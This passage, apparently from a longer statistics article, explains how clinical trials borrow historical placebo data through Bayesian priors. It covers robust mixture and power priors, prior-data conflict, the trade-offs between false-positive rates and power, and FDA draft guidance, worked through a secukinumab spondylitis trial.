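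Most of the loss comes from τ. At a response rate of 25%, one patient's result has a variance σ² of about 5.4 on the log-odds scale. If τ is 0.36, the common distribution provides only as much information as about 42 patients (σ²/τ² = 5.4/0.13), even with unlimited earlier trials. With only these eight trials, μ is uncertain too, and the figure falls to about 34.

The definition of effective sample size is less settled when the prior isn't a single beta distribution. Weber calculates it in three ways for the same MAP prior:

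- Matching the prior's mean and variance to those of a beta distribution gives 24 patients.
- Measuring how sharply the prior curves at its peak gives 95.
- A third method, which averages the information over the whole prior, gives 38.

Weber recommends the third because only it is predictively consistent, meaning that observing ten more patients raises the effective sample size by ten on average. An investigator who relied on the figure of 95 could enroll far too few placebo patients.

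### What if the new placebo group disagrees?

In the trial, 14 of 23 patients responded to secukinumab and 1 of 6 to placebo. After combining these results with the priors, the investigators estimated response rates of 59.2% and 24.5%, a difference of 34.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 56.4). The trial met its success criterion, which was a probability above 95% that secukinumab was better. It would also have met it without borrowing, since a uniform prior for the placebo rate gives a probability of about 96%.

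Suppose instead that 4 of the 6 placebo patients had responded. The placebo response rate would have been 67%, higher than the 61% in the secukinumab group. But with the Beta(11, 32) prior, the estimated placebo rate would have been only 30.6%, and the probability that secukinumab was better would still have been about 99%. The trial would have counted as a success because the prior has the weight of 43 patients, and only six patients in the trial received placebo.

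Statisticians call such a disagreement prior-data conflict. The remedy that Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) propose in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* is to mix the historical prior with a vague one:

prior = w × historical prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

Here w is the probability, before the new data, that the old trials are relevant. The data then change this weight according to how well each prior predicted them. If f is the probability that a prior gave to the observed result, the new weight on the historical prior is

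w × f_historical / (w × f_historical + (1 − w) × f_vague)

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023), in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, apply this to the spondylitis trial with a w of 0.75 and a uniform vague prior. The uniform prior gives each of the seven possible results, from 0 to 6 responders, a probability of 1/7. For four responders, the calculation is

0.75 × 0.043 / (0.75 × 0.043 + 0.25 × 0.143) = 0.475

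| | 1 of 6 responds | 4 of 6 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the historical prior | 0.338 | 0.043 |
| Probability under the uniform prior | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| New weight on the historical prior | 88% | 47% |
| Estimated placebo rate, historical prior alone | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Estimated placebo rate, mixture | 24.6% | 47.4% |

The mixture hardly changes the estimate when the six patients' result agrees with the old trials. With the conflicting result, the 95% interval runs from 20% to 87%, because the data aren't enough to determine whether the old trials are irrelevant or the six patients were unusual. The probability that secukinumab is better then falls to roughly 70%, so the trial would fail.

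Even four responders are only mild evidence of conflict, since the historical prior gives a probability of about 5% to four or more. Holzhauer and Weber point out in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* that an analyst can rarely diagnose a conflict with confidence from so few patients, and that it is better to think of degrees of tension between prior and data.

The analyst still has to choose the weight w. Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that putting a probability distribution on w, as some analysts do to allow for uncertainty, gives the same estimated response rate as fixing w at the distribution's mean. They suggest choosing from a few round values, such as 0.9, 0.75 or 0.5.

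Other methods set the weight w after comparing the old and new data. *WOW* (2025) describes two of them. One reduces borrowing based on a difference in response rates that doctors would consider clinically important, and the other based on a threshold for the p-value of the new data under the historical prior. With both, the analyst has to choose a threshold instead of w.

### Other ways to limit borrowing

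The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) compares several approaches. It mainly distinguishes static methods, which borrow the same amount whatever the new data are, from dynamic methods, which borrow less when old and new data differ.

A power prior is usually static. It raises the likelihood of the historical data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

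prior ∝ (likelihood of historical data)^δ × initial prior

A power prior with a δ of 0.08 counts each of the 513 earlier patients as 0.08 of a new one. Starting from a uniform prior, this gives Beta(11.2, 31.9), almost exactly the prior the investigators used. It would therefore perform just as badly if four placebo patients responded. A power prior also treats the 513 patients as one group, so the variation between trials does not affect δ.

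Commensurate priors make borrowing dynamic by centring the new group's parameter on the historical one, with a variance estimated from the data that sets how far the two may differ. If the old and new results are close, the estimated variance is small and the model borrows heavily. But with a single historical source, the prior for the variance strongly influences the result, as it did with two student cohorts.

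Partial exchangeability allows a group's parameter to come from outside the distribution the other groups share. In *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019), the new trial's parameter comes from the common distribution with probability w and from a separate vague prior otherwise. This is the same robust mixture, stated as an assumption about the groups. The paper also suggests an extension in which every trial has its own weight.

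In the spondylitis data, such a model could treat trial 7 as an exception because only 12% of its placebo patients responded. The other seven trials have an overall rate of 27% and vary less, so the prior for a new group would be narrower and slightly higher. That is an improvement if trial 7 was unusual in a way that the new trial isn't. If nobody knows why its rate was low, the next trial could be another exception, and the prior would be too narrow unless the model allowed for that too.

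Holzhauer and Weber use a different model that lets all the historical trials differ from the new ones by a common shift. The prior for the shift has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so the model borrows slightly less when the old and new data disagree a little and almost nothing when they disagree a lot. The robust mixture changes more abruptly. In the spondylitis example, its weight on the historical prior falls from 86% with two placebo responders to 14% with five. Holzhauer and Weber report that, in simulations of event times, the shift model does better when the disagreement is moderate, and the two methods do about equally well when there is no disagreement or an obvious one.

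The shift model was also applied to heart attacks and similar events in 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Control patients in those trials had 0.013 events per patient-year, compared with 0.009 in 64 historical trials. Ordinary borrowing from the historical trials lowered the estimated control rate, which made rosiglitazone look more dangerous. The shift model relied less on the historical trials and gave a lower estimate of the drug's risk, but the conclusions barely changed because the new trials were large.

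### Errors, false positives and power as the placebo rate drifts

The next table gives the typical error of the estimated placebo rate, in percentage points, for a new group of six. The historical prior is Beta(11, 32), with a weight of 0.75 in the mixture.

| True placebo rate | Group's own rate | Historical prior | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.7 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 20.0 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
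| 50% | 20.4 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 17.7 | 43.4 | 23.9 |

The robust mixture triples the error at 25%, where the old trials are a good guide. At 40% it gives no benefit, because six patients are seldom enough to detect a drift of that size. It helps most when the drift is extreme, but even then the group's own rate is more accurate.

If patients on placebo do better than historical data suggest, an ineffective drug can look effective. Weber and colleagues calculated how often a trial with the spondylitis design would meet its criterion for success if secukinumab had no effect, both with a MAP prior alone and with 20% of the prior's weight on a vague component.

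| True response rate in both groups | MAP prior | Robust MAP prior |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| 75% | 59.8% | 17.3% |

They add that placebo rates above 48% would be very unusual under the prior. Still, the false positive rate is 19% at a placebo rate of 50%, so a robust component reduces the danger but does not remove it. Drift toward lower placebo rates makes real benefits harder to detect. If the true placebo rate were 10%, the estimate under the Beta(11, 32) prior would average about 24%, so the drug would seem about 14 points less effective than it was.

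Taking these risks increases a trial's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. Weber calculates how large an improvement over placebo each design would detect 80% of the time if the true placebo rate equals the prior mean.

| Patients on drug and placebo | Prior for placebo rate | Detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 6 | Uniform | 52.9 points |
| 24 and 24 | Uniform | 34.1 points |
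| 24 and 6 | Robust MAP | 36.8 points |
| 24 and 6 | MAP | 30.2 points |

With the robust prior, a trial with six placebo patients performs almost as well as one with 24 and no borrowing. Schmidli and colleagues also proposed a design in which investigators set the size of the control group during the trial. According to *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, they compare the new controls with the historical ones at an interim analysis and recruit fewer controls afterwards if the two agree.

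### Why strict control of false positives cancels the gain

Regulators normally limit the false positive rate, usually to 2.5% for a one-sided test. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that under such a limit, borrowing cannot increase power in many standard situations, even if the borrowing is dynamic. The historical data are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any method of borrowing amounts to a rule about which new results count as success. For many common tests, statisticians already know the rule with the highest power for a given false positive rate, and it doesn't use historical data.

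One example is a trial of a cancer treatment in 40 children, with a false positive limit of 5%. The treatment is of no interest if only 20% respond. Without borrowing earlier data, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, and the false positive rate is 4.3%. Suppose 12 of 40 adults responded in an earlier trial, and the analyst counts each adult as one child. The posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 20% then passes 95% when only 11 children respond.

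| Responders needed | False positive rate | Power if 35% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 69% |
| 11 (full borrowing) | 16.1% | 88% |

An analyst could get the same increase in power without any adult data by lowering the requirement to 11. If the analyst instead raises the posterior probability threshold until the false positive rate is back below 5%, the requirement returns to 13 and the gain in power disappears.

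The spondylitis design is consistent with this, because it does not strictly control false positives, which would mean keeping to the limit at every possible placebo rate. At a placebo rate of 25%, it has more power and a false positive rate of only 2%, but at 50% its false positive rate is far above the limit. Borrowing from historical controls moves false positives from placebo rates that investigators expect to rates they consider unlikely.

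Some investigators openly accept this trade-off. Tigris, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, uses a prior based on an earlier trial. The paper explaining the plan, *Bayesian methods*, acknowledges that the false positive rate will exceed 5% and argues that a stricter threshold would make the prior pointless. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) suggests judging a design by its power divided by its false positive rate. By that measure, full borrowing makes the design of the children's trial worse, lowering the ratio from about 16 to 5.5.

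### Average performance over plausible drift

Defenders of borrowing reply that the false positive rate is calculated by assuming the treatment doesn't work, whereas researchers borrow because they have evidence that it may. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues themselves conclude that using external data requires replacing strict control of the false positive rate with a more suitable measure. The FDA's draft guidance accepts this for trials where the agency and the company agree that the design needn't be calibrated to the false positive rate. It recommends averaging power, error and coverage over a prior for the unknown parameters, and calculating how often a declared success would be correct.

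In the children's trial, the looser 11-responder rule is about as reliable as the usual 13-responder rule only if the adult data are relevant. Suppose the true response rate is either 20% or 35%, with even odds before any data. Without adult data, a success under the 13-responder rule is correct 94% of the time. If the treatment works equally well in adults and children, the 12 responses among 40 adults raise the probability of the higher rate to 71%, and a success under the 11-responder rule is then correct 93% of the time. If the adult results are irrelevant to children, the odds stay even and a success under the 11-responder rule is correct 84% of the time.

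Averaging also helps in choosing between priors. Suppose the new placebo rate usually comes from the historical prior, but with some probability the new trial is unlike the old ones and any rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of the three estimates for a group of six.

| Chance that the new trial is unlike the old | Group's own rate | Historical prior | Robust mixture |
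|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| 25% | 17.4 | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 17.1 | 23.9 | 13.6 |

The historical prior alone is the best choice only if that chance is below about 4%. The mixture beats the group's own rate unless the chance is above about 90%. With milder forms of drift, the historical prior would do better than it does here.

These averages are only as reliable as the distribution used to compute them. A company that is optimistic about its old data when it analyses the trial will probably also be optimistic when it evaluates the design, and both mistakes favour borrowing. The FDA therefore asks for results under several plausible distributions, including pessimistic ones, and for simulations with no treatment effect. Average performance is a better basis than strict control for deciding whether to borrow, but a regulator also needs the false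 positive rate at each plausible placebo rate, because an average can hide a drift that would lead to approval of a useless drug.

### Conditions for using historical controls

Stuart Pocock (1976), in *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials*, set out six conditions for a historical control group:

1. It received the same precisely defined treatment as the new controls.
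2. It took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules.
3. The investigators assessed the outcome in the same way.
4. Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution.
5. The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the results would differ.

Few historical groups meet all six criteria, and placebo groups from other companies' trials usually fail the fifth. A hierarchical model requires the groups to be exchangeable but not identical, and it can adjust for known differences. For example, the FDA describes a proposed multiple sclerosis trial in children that made adult data more relevant by modelling how relapse rates vary with age.

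The FDA's draft guidance, issued for comment in January 2026, has much in common with Pocock's list. It asks whether the patients, outcomes and treatments match, how recent the data are, and whether standard care has changed. It also sets conditions on how companies choose and use the data:

- They should set the rules for selecting sources before searching for them, so that they can't pick only favourable studies.
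- They should preferably have data on individual patients, which let them adjust for differences between groups.
- They should explain why a trial without borrowing would be difficult, and report the prior's effective sample size.
- They should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and different amounts of borrowing.

According to the draft, borrowing the difference between treatment and control from an earlier randomised trial is preferable to borrowing a control group alone. If better general care raises response rates in both groups, the difference may stay the same, but the old placebo rate will be too low. The main analysis of the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022, borrowed in this way from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

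Controls within a single trial can also come from different periods. A platform trial adds and drops treatments over several years, so a treatment that joins late can be compared with controls who enrolled before it. The FDA cites two such trials, in brain and pancreatic cancer, whose analyses try to account for changes in outcomes over time. Early and late controls, like other cohorts that arrive in order, are not exchangeable if outcomes are improving.
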